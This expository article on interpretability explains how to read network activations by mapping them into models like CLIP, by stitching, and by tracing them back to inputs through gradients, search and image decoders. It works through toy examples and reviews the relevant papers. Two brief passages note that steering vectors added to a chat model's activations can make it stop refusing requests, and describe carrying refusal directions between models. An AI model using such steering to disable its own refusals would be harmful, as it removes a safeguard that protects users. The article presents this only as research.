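# Interpreting learned representations by mapping them into trained models and by tracing them back to inputs

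## Learned representations and two ways to read them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the shape of the chain, but training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by automatically adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what the intermediate results should stand for, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out afterwards how a network arrives at its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

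The intermediate results are lists of numbers, often thousands long, and people learn very little from reading them directly. One way to interpret a list is to map it into a second, well-trained model whose outputs people can read, such as words, images or labels. Another is to trace the list back to the inputs that produce or change it. The two methods fail in different ways, which a small invented example can show.

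### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and computes a new list of numbers from them. The second layer computes another list from that one, and so on up to the output. The list a layer computes for an input is the network's representation of the input at that layer, also called its activation. The list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 2,048 numbers, a common size in vision models, fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

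Language models need one more term. Nearly all of them are transformers, an architecture that works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token position. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its own result to them, so after layer ℓ the vector at a position is

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting vector for the token and u_k is whatever layer k added. This running sum is the residual stream, and it is the usual place to take measurements.

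Reading a vector one entry at a time often fails because a single entry, or neuron, may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore moved on to directions, which are fixed mixtures of entries. If a layer has only two neurons, and a dog in the photograph moves the activation along (0.6, 0.8), we can measure how much "dog" an activation contains by multiplying it by this direction entry by entry and adding the results. The activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The first neuron is higher in the picture without the dog, so looking at that neuron alone would lead to the wrong conclusion.

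The linear representation hypothesis says that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Considerable evidence supports a weak version, in which some concepts are stored this way. Part of that evidence comes from steering, where adding a suitable vector to a chat model's activations as it runs can make it refuse requests or stop refusing them. The strong version, which covers all concepts, has counterexamples, including concepts that seem to occupy a curved surface in the space. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

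### Gradients and invariance

The gradient is the basic tool for tracing a number inside the network back to the input. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises some internal number by 0.002, then the derivative of that number with respect to that pixel is 0.2. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives, one for each pixel, and a single backward sweep through the layers computes them all. (For a whole vector of internal numbers, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian.) A saliency map plots the size of each pixel's derivative as a picture, bright where the internal number is sensitive to the input and dark elsewhere. The gradient describes only very small changes to one particular input, so it may not predict what would happen if half the photograph vanished.

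An invariance is a change of input that leaves the representation the same. Networks need many invariances, for example to recognize a dog on either side of a photograph, in sun or in shade. Invariances also limit what can be read from a representation. If two inputs have the same vector, no method that starts from the vector alone can recover how they differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi illustrated this for an early image classifier in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They took the 1,000 numbers that the network computes just before its final probabilities and searched for images that produce nearly the same numbers. They show five different images for a single photograph, all practically equivalent for the network's later computation. Several layers of the network still held photographically accurate information about the image, and the invariance built up gradually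 across layers.

### Translating forwards and tracing backwards

The studied model, up to the layer of interest, is a function f that maps an input x to a representation z = f(x). In the forward approach, we fit a map T from z into a reading model, an already trained model that people can interpret, and then read T(z). In the backward approach, we use the studied model itself to find which input x, or which change in x, produces z or a change in z.

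Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, give a clean case of the forward approach. Their reading model is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text (an encoder is a model that turns an input into a vector) and whose training puts both kinds of vector into a common space. They run the same photographs through CLIP and through the studied model, and look for the matrix W and the constant vector b that make the average of

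‖ Wz + b − c ‖²

as small as possible, where c is CLIP's vector for the photograph that gave z. Multiplication by a matrix plus a constant is an affine map. Once W and b are in place, one can carry over the vector of any new photograph and compare it with CLIP's vector for a phrase, "red food" for instance, with no further training. The procedure is related to stitching, in which an experimenter feeds one network's activations, through a small fitted map, into the later layers of another.

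Moayeri and colleagues keep T affine because a more flexible function might change the meaning of the representations it maps. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a network with random weights to an experimenter's chosen causal model. An affine map is much less able to do this, because each of its outputs is just the score along one direction plus a constant. For the same reason, it will tend to miss anything the studied model does not store along directions.

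Gradients are one form of the backward approach. Search is the other: start from random noise and keep adjusting the image x until f(x) comes close to the given z. In the formulation of Mahendran and Vedaldi the search minimises

‖ f(x) − z ‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty on images that do not look like photographs and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty acts as a prior, a preference for certain results regardless of z. Some such preference is hard to avoid, because the representation may have lost much of the fine detail that makes a picture recognisable to a person. But part of what the search returns then comes from R, and the picture itself does not show which part.

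*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an older and simpler tool, the labelled probe. This is a small classifier trained to predict one property, such as part of speech, from the activation, using examples annotated for that property. A probe can only detect a property that someone chose and labelled in advance. By contrast, a reading model can describe the activation using its whole vocabulary, and a backward trace leads to inputs in which a person may notice something nobody thought to look for.

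### A cow on a beach

For example, an encoder might detect only cows. Its representation is a single number z, which is so close to 1 for pictures with a cow and so close to 0 for pictures without one that the arithmetic below can use 1 and 0. But z must vary smoothly with the input. If it jumped from exactly 0 to exactly 1 at some threshold, its gradient on either side of the jump would be zero for every pixel, including the cow's, and therefore useless.

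The reading model marks photographs as containing grass (1) or not (0), and gets this right. Someone fits T on 1,000 photographs, half of them with a cow. Cows being what they are, 450 of the 500 cow pictures contain grass, against 50 of the other 500. Least squares, the method that minimises the average squared error, has only two values of z to work with here, and the best it can do is to return the average for each, which is 0.1 at z = 0 and 0.9 at z = 1. The fitted map is therefore

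grass = 0.1 + 0.8z.

If the encoder receives a photograph of a cow on a beach, z is 1 and T returns 0.9 for grass. The picture contains no grass, and z contains no information about its background. The 0.9 measures how often the cows in the 1,000 photographs stand on grass, and T returns it for every cow.

The usual check, measuring error on fresh photographs from the same collection, would not have revealed the problem. The average squared error there is 0.09, against 0.25 for always guessing the average, so the map explains 64% of the variance in the grass marks (0% would be no better than the constant guess, and 100% would be perfect). This alone does not show that the encoder represents grass. Belinkov's main objection to probes also applies to fitted maps. The experimenter trains them separately from the studied model, so their success shows that z correlates with the property, but not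 whether the property affects what the model does.

The gradient of z shows the mistake. It is zero on the sand in the beach photograph and on the grass in any pasture photograph, and nonzero only on the cow's pixels. A zero gradient covers only tiny changes, so a careful person would also paint over the whole meadow and check that z doesn't change. In this example it doesn't, because the encoder is invariant to the background.

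Cows and pastures also go together in real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper also reports that a classifier trained on wildlife-camera pictures had an error rate of 19% at the camera sites in its training data and 41% at new ones. In these cases recognition itself failed, probably because it relied on the background, whereas the invented encoder recognises cows perfectly and the fault is all in T. Either kind of encoder could produce a forward reading of 0.9 for grass. The gradient on the grass would normally distinguish them, since only an encoder that responds to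 grass can have a gradient there.

More varied fitting data would have improved the map. Adding 400 pictures of cows without grass and 400 of grass without cows means that half the pictures contain grass whether or not there is a cow. The slope then drops from 0.8 to 0, and the map returns 0.5 for every picture, which is all that z can support. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found a similar dependence on coverage in language models. They used a linear map to carry a refusal direction from one model to another. Adding such a direction to a chat model's activations makes the model decline even harmless requests. When they fitted the map on school mathematics problems alone, the carried direction had 2% of the effect of the receiving model's own refusal direction. Fitting it on ordinary questions from nine domains raised this to 54%, and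 including 32 more prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, raised it to 102%. Broader data thus revealed a real correspondence between the two language models, whereas in the cow example it showed that there was nothing to find.

### Two cues and a zero gradient

In the beach example, the gradient corrects the map. In other, equally simple cases, the gradient fails and the map is right, so the gradient should not always override the map.

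Let z depend on two cues, a for a horned head and b for a patched hide, each 1 when visible and 0 when not, with

z = min(1, a + b).

Either cue alone brings z to its maximum of 1, and adding the other has no effect. For a photograph that shows both, a = b = 1, so the sum is 2 and z is 1. If the head is faded slightly, to a = 0.99, the sum is 1.99 and z is still 1. The same is true of the hide. Both gradients are therefore zero, and a saliency map would be dark all over the cow, although z depends only on these two cues. Deleting one cue doesn't reveal this dependence either, because with a = 0 the sum is 1 and z is unchanged. z falls to 0 only when both are deleted. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this form to argue against relying on plain gradients. This condition is called saturation,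 and they point out that a neuron can carry meaningful information even where its gradient is zero.

The forward reading works here. Suppose every cow picture shows at least one of the cues and the other pictures show neither. Then z is 1 for every cow picture and 0 for the rest, least squares gives cow = z, and the photograph with both cues correctly gets a reading of 1. But the map cannot recover which cues made z equal 1. If a third of the cow pictures show only the head, a third only the hide and a third both, then a map fitted to "head visible" returns 2/3 for every cow picture.

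Shrikumar and colleagues repair the backward approach by comparing the input with a reference input instead of changing it slightly. If the reference is a picture with neither cue, z rises from 0 to 1 between the reference and the photograph, and their method, DeepLIFT, assigns 0.5 of that rise to each cue. However, the result depends on which reference the user chooses. If the reference already shows the head, z does not change, and the hide gets no credit. A blank background is the natural reference for images of handwritten digits, but it is much less obvious what a neutral reference would be for a photograph of a cow.

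Search can also get past the saturation. From several random starting points, it may find a head alone, a hide alone or both, and comparing the results shows that either cue is enough. In the beach example, though, search is the less trustworthy of the backward methods. Any background is compatible with z = 1 as long as there is a cow in front of it, so the prior alone determines the background, and a prior learned from ordinary photographs may well produce grass instead of a beach.

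## Fitting a map from one model's representation to another's

The researcher fits the map T to pairs (z, c), where z is the studied model's activation and c is the reading model's activation for the same input. Only T is adjusted, and the weights of both models stay fixed.

Moayeri and colleagues took their pairs from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that about a fifth of the training photographs were enough. Before fitting, they rescaled each model's activations to a common variance, because some networks produce activations so small that limited numerical precision spoils the fit.

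### What the translation has to match

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a good translation. The most direct choice is to make T(z) close to c, which gives the squared error ‖T(z) − c‖² of the previous section. The alternative is to look at what the reading model does with T(z). Write r for the reading model's later layers, so that r(c) is its normal output. One can then fit T so that r(T(z)) gives the correct label for the input, or so that it reproduces r(c). Or one can ask for the studied model's behaviour, as Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does by minimising the average of

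D( s(z), r(T(z)) ),

where s stands for the studied model's own later layers and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

These losses favor different maps. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) argues that matching activations can be too strict because it penalizes errors along directions that the later layers ignore, while matching outputs can be too lenient because an odd activation that happens to produce the right answer goes unpenalized. As a compromise, the paper compares activations at the point where T's output enters the reading model and at every later layer through the second-to-last.

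The most useful comparison for interpretation comes from Moayeri and colleagues, who fitted maps into CLIP in two ways. One version matched CLIP's image vectors, and the other used labels, adjusting T until each translated vector was most similar to CLIP's text vector for the right ImageNet class. The label version was about 5% more accurate on average on tasks close to ImageNet, but about 11% worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures or hair colour. A label loss does not penalise T for discarding information that does not help to separate the 1,000 classes, so matching image vectors is better for studying concepts outside those classes.

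Whatever the loss, T has to stay simple, or a reading may describe T's abilities instead of the studied model's. Athanasiadis and colleagues want T to be flexible enough to connect the two networks without making the combination more capable than its two parts. Most papers use an affine map. In convolutional networks, where an activation is a grid of vectors covering the image, T usually applies the same affine map to each vector separately, so it cannot combine information from different parts of the image. Grant restricts T further, to a matrix with orthonormal rows times a single scale factor, so that it cannot stretch some directions more than others.

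However, even an affine map can do more than align two representations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined a digit classifier to itself through a fitted map, and the classifier's accuracy went up. A map that only aligned the two halves would have left the accuracy unchanged.

### From stitching to maps without pairs

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, using linear layers to join image classifiers. In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived the technique to compare networks. They fitted a map from the output of network A's first layers to the input of network B's last layers, and counted the two networks as compatible where they were joined if the combination classified about as well as B alone. They expected networks with very different internals to fail this test, and proposed what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, that all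 successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

If representations are that similar, a fitted map may be unnecessary. Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations in 2022. They choose k inputs as anchors and describe any other input by its similarity to each of them,

( cos(z, a₁), …, cos(z, a_k) ),

where a₁ to a_k are the network's own vectors for the anchors and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose a second network's space is a rotated and uniformly enlarged copy of the first. Every angle is then the same in both, and so is the list of cosines, although the raw vectors look nothing alike. The method still needs both networks to process the same k anchors. It also fails to the extent that the second network stretches some directions more than others, since stretching changes angles.

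Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, drop the pairs altogether. Their method, vec2vec, translates between text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector. Each encoder gets its own input adapter A, a shared translator S follows, and training aims at

S(A₁(u)) ≈ S(A₂(v))

whenever u and v are two encoders' vectors for the same text, although training never shows which u belongs to which v. All it has to go on is the shape of the two clouds of points. The general idea, which earlier work used for translating between languages without parallel texts, is to make the translated cloud resemble the real one and to require that a vector return to its starting point after a round trip.

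For one pair of encoders, the translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.80 with the true ones, and 99% were closer to their true vector than to any other in a batch of 8,192. The cosine means little alone, since optimal transport, a standard way to match two clouds of points, reached 0.70 but picked out the right text about 0% of the time. Vectors from one encoder can all point in broadly the same direction, so a translation can have a high cosine with the true vector and still lose everything that distinguishes one text from another. The test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, all from a question-answering collection. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), tries to do the alignment with linear transformations.

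### Reading image networks through CLIP

Text-To-Concept, the method of Moayeri and colleagues, again uses paired data and the plain regression. The paper reports two measures of fit on held-out photographs. The first is R², the fraction of variance explained, which exceeded 0.6 for many pairs of networks. The second is retained accuracy, which is the receiving network's accuracy when its classification layer is given T(z), divided by its accuracy with its own activations. For example, a network that classifies 76% of images correctly with its own activations and 72% with translated ones would retain about 95% of its accuracy.

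Retained accuracy can be high even when R² is modest, because a classification layer is insensitive to much of the variation in its input. Accuracy went up when the source models were supervised vision transformers (transformers that learn to classify images from labelled examples), which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to these models' richer representations. High retained accuracy therefore shows that the translated vectors are easy to classify, but it is weaker evidence that they are the vectors the receiving network would have computed.

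Once a network's activations are mapped into CLIP's space, the network can sort images into categories specified only by name. Each image is assigned to the category whose CLIP text vector has the highest cosine similarity to T(z). This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the categories. The networks in the study had about 25 million weights each, compared with about 80 million for CLIP's image encoder, and their training sets were roughly 0.3% the size of CLIP's. Self-supervised vision transformers, which are trained on unlabelled photographs, still sorted images into 17 kinds of animal with 85% accuracy.

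Most of the networks beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test consisted of eleven plain patches, one for each colour, so a single patch changes the score by nine percentage points. At recognising digits, most did barely better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues plausibly suggest that networks trained on ImageNet do not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. Another possible explanation is that T was also fitted on ImageNet photographs, where digits are rare, and may never have learned to carry over whatever the networks do represent about them. CLIP also did poorly on handwritten digits.

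Moayeri and colleagues then built a classifier whose reasoning people can follow, using RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes, such as colours and parts of objects. They translated the activations of a ResNet-50, a common kind of convolutional network, into CLIP's space, scored each image against the 28 attribute names, and trained a linear layer to predict the class from those scores alone. The scores had an average AUROC of 0.8 for detecting the attributes, which means that a randomly chosen image with an attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it about 80% of the time. The scores were most reliable for parts and least reliable for colours, which makes the result on colour patches look even less informative.

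The final classifier was right on 93.8% of images, compared with 94.5% for one that received the true attribute labels. This small gap is a little suspicious, given how imperfect the attribute scores are. The 28 scores are continuous and probably carry information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after. A large weight on "wings" may therefore partly reflect something else that the "wings" score picks up. The explanations are still useful for debugging. In one case the classifier mistook a truck for a ship, and the attribute that most favoured "ship" was the colour blue, presumably because of the sky.

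The reverse procedure, concept-to-text, produces words without a list of candidates. Moayeri and colleagues took the vector that a classifier's last layer uses to score each ImageNet class, translated it into CLIP's space, and gave it to ZeroCap, a captioning method in which a CLIP vector guides the language model GPT-2. ZeroCap then had to add one word to the prompt "Image of a". Crowd workers who saw a collage of photographs from the class judged 95.14% of the words relevant for a ResNet-50, 94.48% for a Swin transformer and 92.18% for a self-supervised vision transformer.

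The result shows that the translated vectors are roughly correct. But relevance is an easy standard to meet. "Dog" is relevant to all of ImageNet's many dog breeds, so a method could pass without telling one breed from another. Class vectors are also an easy case, because training has shaped each of them to pick out something with a name, while an arbitrary direction in a middle layer may not correspond to anything with a name.

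### Going from few dimensions to many

Translations out of CLIP retained noticeably less accuracy than translations into it. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's vectors having fewer entries than those of most networks in the study. If z has 512 entries and c has 2,048, every output Wz + b of an affine map lies in a flat 512-dimensional slice of the larger space, and the map cannot reproduce any part of c outside that slice. If the variance of c were spread evenly over all 2,048 directions, no affine map could explain more than 512/2,048, or 25%, of it.

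Real activations are less even, which is why such maps can work. Moayeri and colleagues also compared networks along their top 40 principal components, the directions in which their activations vary most. Among CLIP models, and among ResNets, each top component of one network corresponded largely to the component of the same or neighbouring rank in the other. Supervised vision transformers did not show this pattern.

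The limit on dimensions affects which direction to map in. Moayeri and colleagues also tried translating CLIP's text vectors into the studied model's space, which leaves that model's representation unaltered, but found this less effective. The limit also has a greater effect on the smaller vision transformers, which have fewer dimensions than CLIP. They lost the most when T had to match CLIP's full vectors instead of just separating the classes. A poor reading from such a network may be due to the regression.

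### Translating only what drives a decision

A translated activation describes the whole image, but people often want to know why a classifier chose a particular label. Text-To-Concept returned "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses this example to motivate TEXTER, which isolates the part of the activation that led to the decision and translates only that part.

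TEXTER uses gradients to find the six neurons that contribute most to the predicted class. It then searches for an image that strongly activates them, runs this "concept image" through the classifier, and translates the activation into CLIP's space with an affine map. Finally, it ranks 130 candidate phrases by similarity. For the cat, the top phrase was "whisker spots". For a picture in which the classifier found a person, Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

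Yamauchi and colleagues classified the concept images again to check whether they preserve the model's original decision. For a ResNet-50, 92% of the images got the original label, but for a vision transformer only 11% did. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when they replaced its neurons with the units of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active units from a large set. But the same change lowered the figure for one self-supervised ResNet from 79% to 48%.

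The evidence for the phrases is weaker than the evidence for the images. The main comparison scores each method's phrases by how well they fit TEXTER's own concept images, which favours TEXTER. The phrases also come from a language model given the predicted class and a vision-language model given the class and the photograph, so the list is full of plausible descriptions of a cat, for example, before the classifier's activation plays any role. One network's explanation for "box turtle" included "burrowing behavior". Yamauchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses context, but it may just as well be something that language models write about box turtles.

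CLIP adds a difficulty because its image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. T learns to map into the image region, but the phrases' vectors are in the text region, so similarities between the two are low even for good matches. For the ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases had an average similarity of 0.227 to the concept images, compared with 0.205 for phrases drawn at random from the list.

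The gap does little harm when ranking phrases for a single image. If every text vector contains the same offset g, every phrase's score for an image vector v includes the same extra term v·g, so the order stays the same, apart from small effects of normalising lengths. But v·g can differ between images, so sorting photographs by how much "red food" they contain is riskier than choosing which of ten phrases best fits one photograph, and a similarity of 0.23 can't be read as an amount.

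### Stitches between unrelated networks

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) raised early doubts about stitching. They found that a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. An early layer normally receives simple patterns such as edges, so the map can hardly have been matching similar representations.

Smith and colleagues took this much further. They trained one network to name the background colour of images that contained no digit, and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. Then they stitched the first into the second, pairing each colour with a digit. The digit network sorted the translated colours into their assigned digit classes with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% accuracy on real digits. The colour images contained no shapes that the first network could have passed to the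 second.

Stitching can work even when random noise replaces the sending network. Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and stitched these clusters into the digit classifier with full success. For an ImageNet classifier, the same kind of noise gave accuracy below 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 96.59% at the third and 100% after that, compared with 76.13% for the classifier on real photographs. They also joined a digit classifier to itself and trained the map to turn each digit into the next, so that an image of a 7 was classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

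Much of this follows from geometry. In a plane, an affine map can send any three points that do not lie on one line to any three targets. With nine or more dimensions, it can generally do the same for ten points. It can therefore send ten tight clusters to the places where the receiving network represents its ten digits, whether the clusters came from colours, photographs or a random number generator. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the main explanation. When they spread the noise clusters out until the clusters overlapped, the stitch became less accurate.

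All these maps used labels or arbitrary pairings, whereas Text-To-Concept matches activations on the same photographs. That reduces the geometric problem, but the problem still partly applies. An encoder might store only which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a picture belongs to, as 1,000 tight clusters in 2,048 dimensions. An affine map could send each cluster to CLIP's average vector for that class. Every lobster would then score well on "red food", although the encoder stores nothing about colour. The cow encoder in the previous section produced grass for the same reason.

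The order of images within a class is evidence against this reading of Text-To-Concept. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked lobster photographs by how well they matched "red food", uncooked lobsters came last. An encoder that stored only the class could not have separated them from cooked ones. They support this point with selected pictures, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

### Directions that the studied model ignores

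The problem takes another form when the extra content really is in the activation but the studied model never uses it. Suppose an activation has two entries, p and q, and the later layers compute their output from p alone. Changing q never changes what the model does. A map into a reading model can use q anyway, because each entry t of its output is a weighted sum of all d entries of the activation,

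t = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_d z_d,

and nothing in the fitting holds the weights on the unused ones at zero. Grant derives this for stitching in general. Whether it is a fault depends on the question. If we want to know what information is present at a layer, q belongs in the reading. If we want to know why the model acted as it did, q is a distraction, and a fluent description of it could be badly misleading.

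Grant's remedy is to test translations by swapping. Model Alignment Search fits a rotation for each network that is meant to put everything that determines its behaviour in the first k entries and the rest in the others. A swap copies the first k rotated entries from one run over those in another, rotates the result back, and lets the second run continue. The swap succeeds if the second run then behaves as the copied content requires. Training includes swaps between the two networks in both directions. It also includes swaps between runs of the same network, which push unused content out of the first k entries. Grant reports the score for the worst direction.

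Swapping is more demanding than stitching. Grant trained small recurrent networks to count between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Swapping needed about four dimensions to transfer this behaviour between networks, while stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, which passes everything through two dimensions. A stitch overwrites the receiving network's whole vector, so it needs only one adequate vector for each behaviour and doesn't have to handle the variation that normally surrounds it. But Grant's procedure may not remove all unused content, and most of the experiments use small networks on counting tasks.

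Athanasiadis and colleagues use the studied model's invariances to fit T. For each training photograph x, they start from noise and search for another image x′ whose activation in the studied model, f(x′), is almost the same as f(x). They fit T to turn f(x′) into the reading model's response to x′, then test it on ordinary photographs. Since f(x) and f(x′) are nearly the same vector, T returns nearly the same response for both, so it must fail on x if the reading model responds differently to the two images.

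In the main test, the reading model was a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the studied models was trained on a version of the set in which coloured pixels revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement between the two models in deep layers with every loss tested. With look-alikes, agreement dropped quickly to chance level for every loss that involves the reading model's responses. Fitting on the correct labels still gave high agreement, as it should, because the studied model cannot distinguish the look-alikes from the originals.

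The test may be too strict for some purposes. Look-alikes that start from noise are unlike anything in either network's training, so a disagreement about them may not affect any real photograph. Individual networks also differ in which images they treat as identical. Agreement fell even between two copies that differed only in their random starting weights, although it fell less than between more dissimilar networks. Networks trained on deliberately perturbed images, which makes them more robust, agreed best with one another. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of similarity to check these results against, and their experiments cover only image classifiers.

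*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests an easier control, which is to stitch from a network with random weights to estimate how much the map learns by itself. This seems a sensible first check, and it needs no search for new images.

### Carrying a concept into a stronger model

Besides describing a model, a map can carry a concept from a weak model into a strong one. The main problem is then what the weak model fails to capture. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in the blog post *Toy Problem*. Someone trains a simple topic model, which groups books by the words they use, and finds that one group consists of detective stories. They want GPT, a far better model of text, to write detective stories, using the simple model's group only to indicate which kind of book they mean. The result should be as precise as GPT's own model of text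 allows.

This rules out the obvious method of having GPT write many stories and keeping those the simple model accepts, since every mistake in the simple model's boundary would carry over into the selection. Wentworth uses detective stories as a stand-in for human values. The hope is that a system could start from a roughly correct notion of those values and improve it as its model of the world improves.

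A commenter on the post suggests stitching, which here would mean finding a steering vector for detective stories in a small version of GPT-2, translating it into the largest version with a linear map, and checking whether the larger model then writes more detective stories. The commenter argues that success would be good evidence because neither the vector nor the map was fitted to produce that outcome. The commenter had not run the experiment and thought the small model was too weak for it. Armstrong and colleagues have since run a similar experiment with refusal. Their translated direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own refusal direction, provided that the map was fitted on broad enough data.

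That result concerns the strength of the effect, while Wentworth's problem is about precision. Suppose the weak model has a single number that is 1 for detective stories and true-crime reporting, while the strong model represents the two with separate directions. If 70% of the books with a 1 are detective stories, least squares maps the weak model's direction to 0.7 of the strong model's detective direction plus 0.3 of its true-crime direction. Steering with this vector would push the strong model towards both genres. More data of the same kind would only make these weights more exact, because nothing in the weak model separates the two genres.

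The separation has to come from the strong model. One could look for the strong model's concept that overlaps most with the translated one, here the detective direction alone, and use that instead. Another commenter proposes a version of this for models that sort books into clusters. Wentworth replies that measuring overlap assumes a space to measure it in, and that a more complex model will probably use a different space. GPT may also have no single variable for "detective story", in which case no single direction could replace the translated vector.

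## Drawing a representation with an image generator

A reading model can also produce pictures, which can show things that are hard to describe in words, such as the pose of an animal or the layout of a room. A researcher can train a decoder from scratch to turn one layer's activations into images, or freeze a pretrained, general-purpose image generator and fit a map from the activations to its input features, much like the maps into CLIP. The frozen generator needs less data from the studied model and usually makes better-looking pictures. But it learned what pictures look like from data unrelated to the studied model, so it can turn almost any input into a sharp, plausible image.

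### Averages of possible images

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders for AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet stayed fixed. For each layer they trained a separate decoder g to minimise the average of

‖ x − g(z) ‖²

over ImageNet photographs x, where z is the layer's activation for x. The search by Mahendran and Vedaldi compares activations, whereas this loss compares pictures. The decoder that minimises it returns, for each z, the average of all the photographs that produce z, with common kinds of photograph counting for more.

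The average is blurred wherever photographs with the same z differ. Suppose half the photographs with a given z have a white pixel (1) at some spot and the other half have a black one (0). A decoder that always returns white or always returns black has an average squared error of 0.5 there, while one that returns mid-grey (0.5) has an error of only 0.25, so the decoder learns to return grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur as a measure of how invariant the layer is.

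Blur could also come from a weak decoder. For comparison, they trained the same architecture again but let AlexNet's weights change too, so that its layers could learn to keep the information the decoder needed. The pictures from the higher layers became much sharper, so much of the original blur came from information AlexNet discards when it learns only to classify, rather than from a weak decoder.

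Pictures decoded from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals, but lost some fine detail with each layer. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even from the 1,000 numbers of the last layer, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gives sharper pictures from the higher layers, but loses the colours and positions. The two results are compatible because the search can return any image with nearly the right activation, including unrealistic ones, while the decoder averages over real photographs. Among real photographs, z may predict the colour well even if some unrealistic images with other colours have almost the same z.

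The decoder's output therefore combines information from z with general properties of photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox show this with HOG, a hand-designed description of an image by the directions of its edges. They computed it from greyscale images, so it contains no colour information. A decoder for HOG still produced the right colours for sky, sea, grass and trees much of the time, though it left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. When they fed random vectors to the decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers, the outputs were still somewhat realistic images.

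"Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks" tests colour more directly for the last layer of AlexNet. The hue of a photographed red apple was changed to green and to blue, and the activations were decoded. The paper reports that the colour can be reconstructed precisely. A prior learned from photographs would not favour a blue apple, so this is much better evidence that the activations encode colour than a reconstructed green lawn, though it rests on a few pictures. Setting the five largest of the 1,000 activations to zero did little damage to the picture, so most of the information was in the smaller ones, which a person who looked only at the top predictions would have missed.

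### Many pictures from one vector

If z fits a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well, the decoder returns a blurry average that cannot show which alternatives went into it. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) generate the alternatives one at a time with a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM).

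A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to photographs. It then makes new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps. In RCDM, the network that removes the noise also receives the studied model's activation for the photograph, after a fitted layer reduces that activation to 512 numbers. Each representation needs its own RCDM, trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. After training, the experimenter keeps one activation fixed and varies the starting noise, which gives a different picture on each run. If sampling were perfect, the average of very many such pictures would be the blurred image that Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder is trained to produce.

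Bordes and colleagues infer that a vector encodes the features that stay constant across samples generated from it, and not those that vary.

They applied the rule to a common belief about self-supervised image networks. These networks learn from pairs of altered copies of a photograph, such as two different crops, one in greyscale. Training makes the outputs for the two copies more similar, so people had assumed that the representations ignore such alterations, known as augmentations. However, the training loss applies to the output of a projector, a small extra network on top of the main one (the backbone). Researchers usually discard the projector after training and use the backbone's output instead.

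Pictures generated from the same backbone vector had the same object scale and background colours, and were either all in colour or all in greyscale. Those generated from the same projector vector kept the general subject but varied in its context. So the backbones are not invariant to their training augmentations, while the projector output appears to be. Consistent with this, a linear classifier on ImageNet reached 69% to 75% accuracy from the backbones of four self-supervised models, but only 61% to 65% from their projectors.

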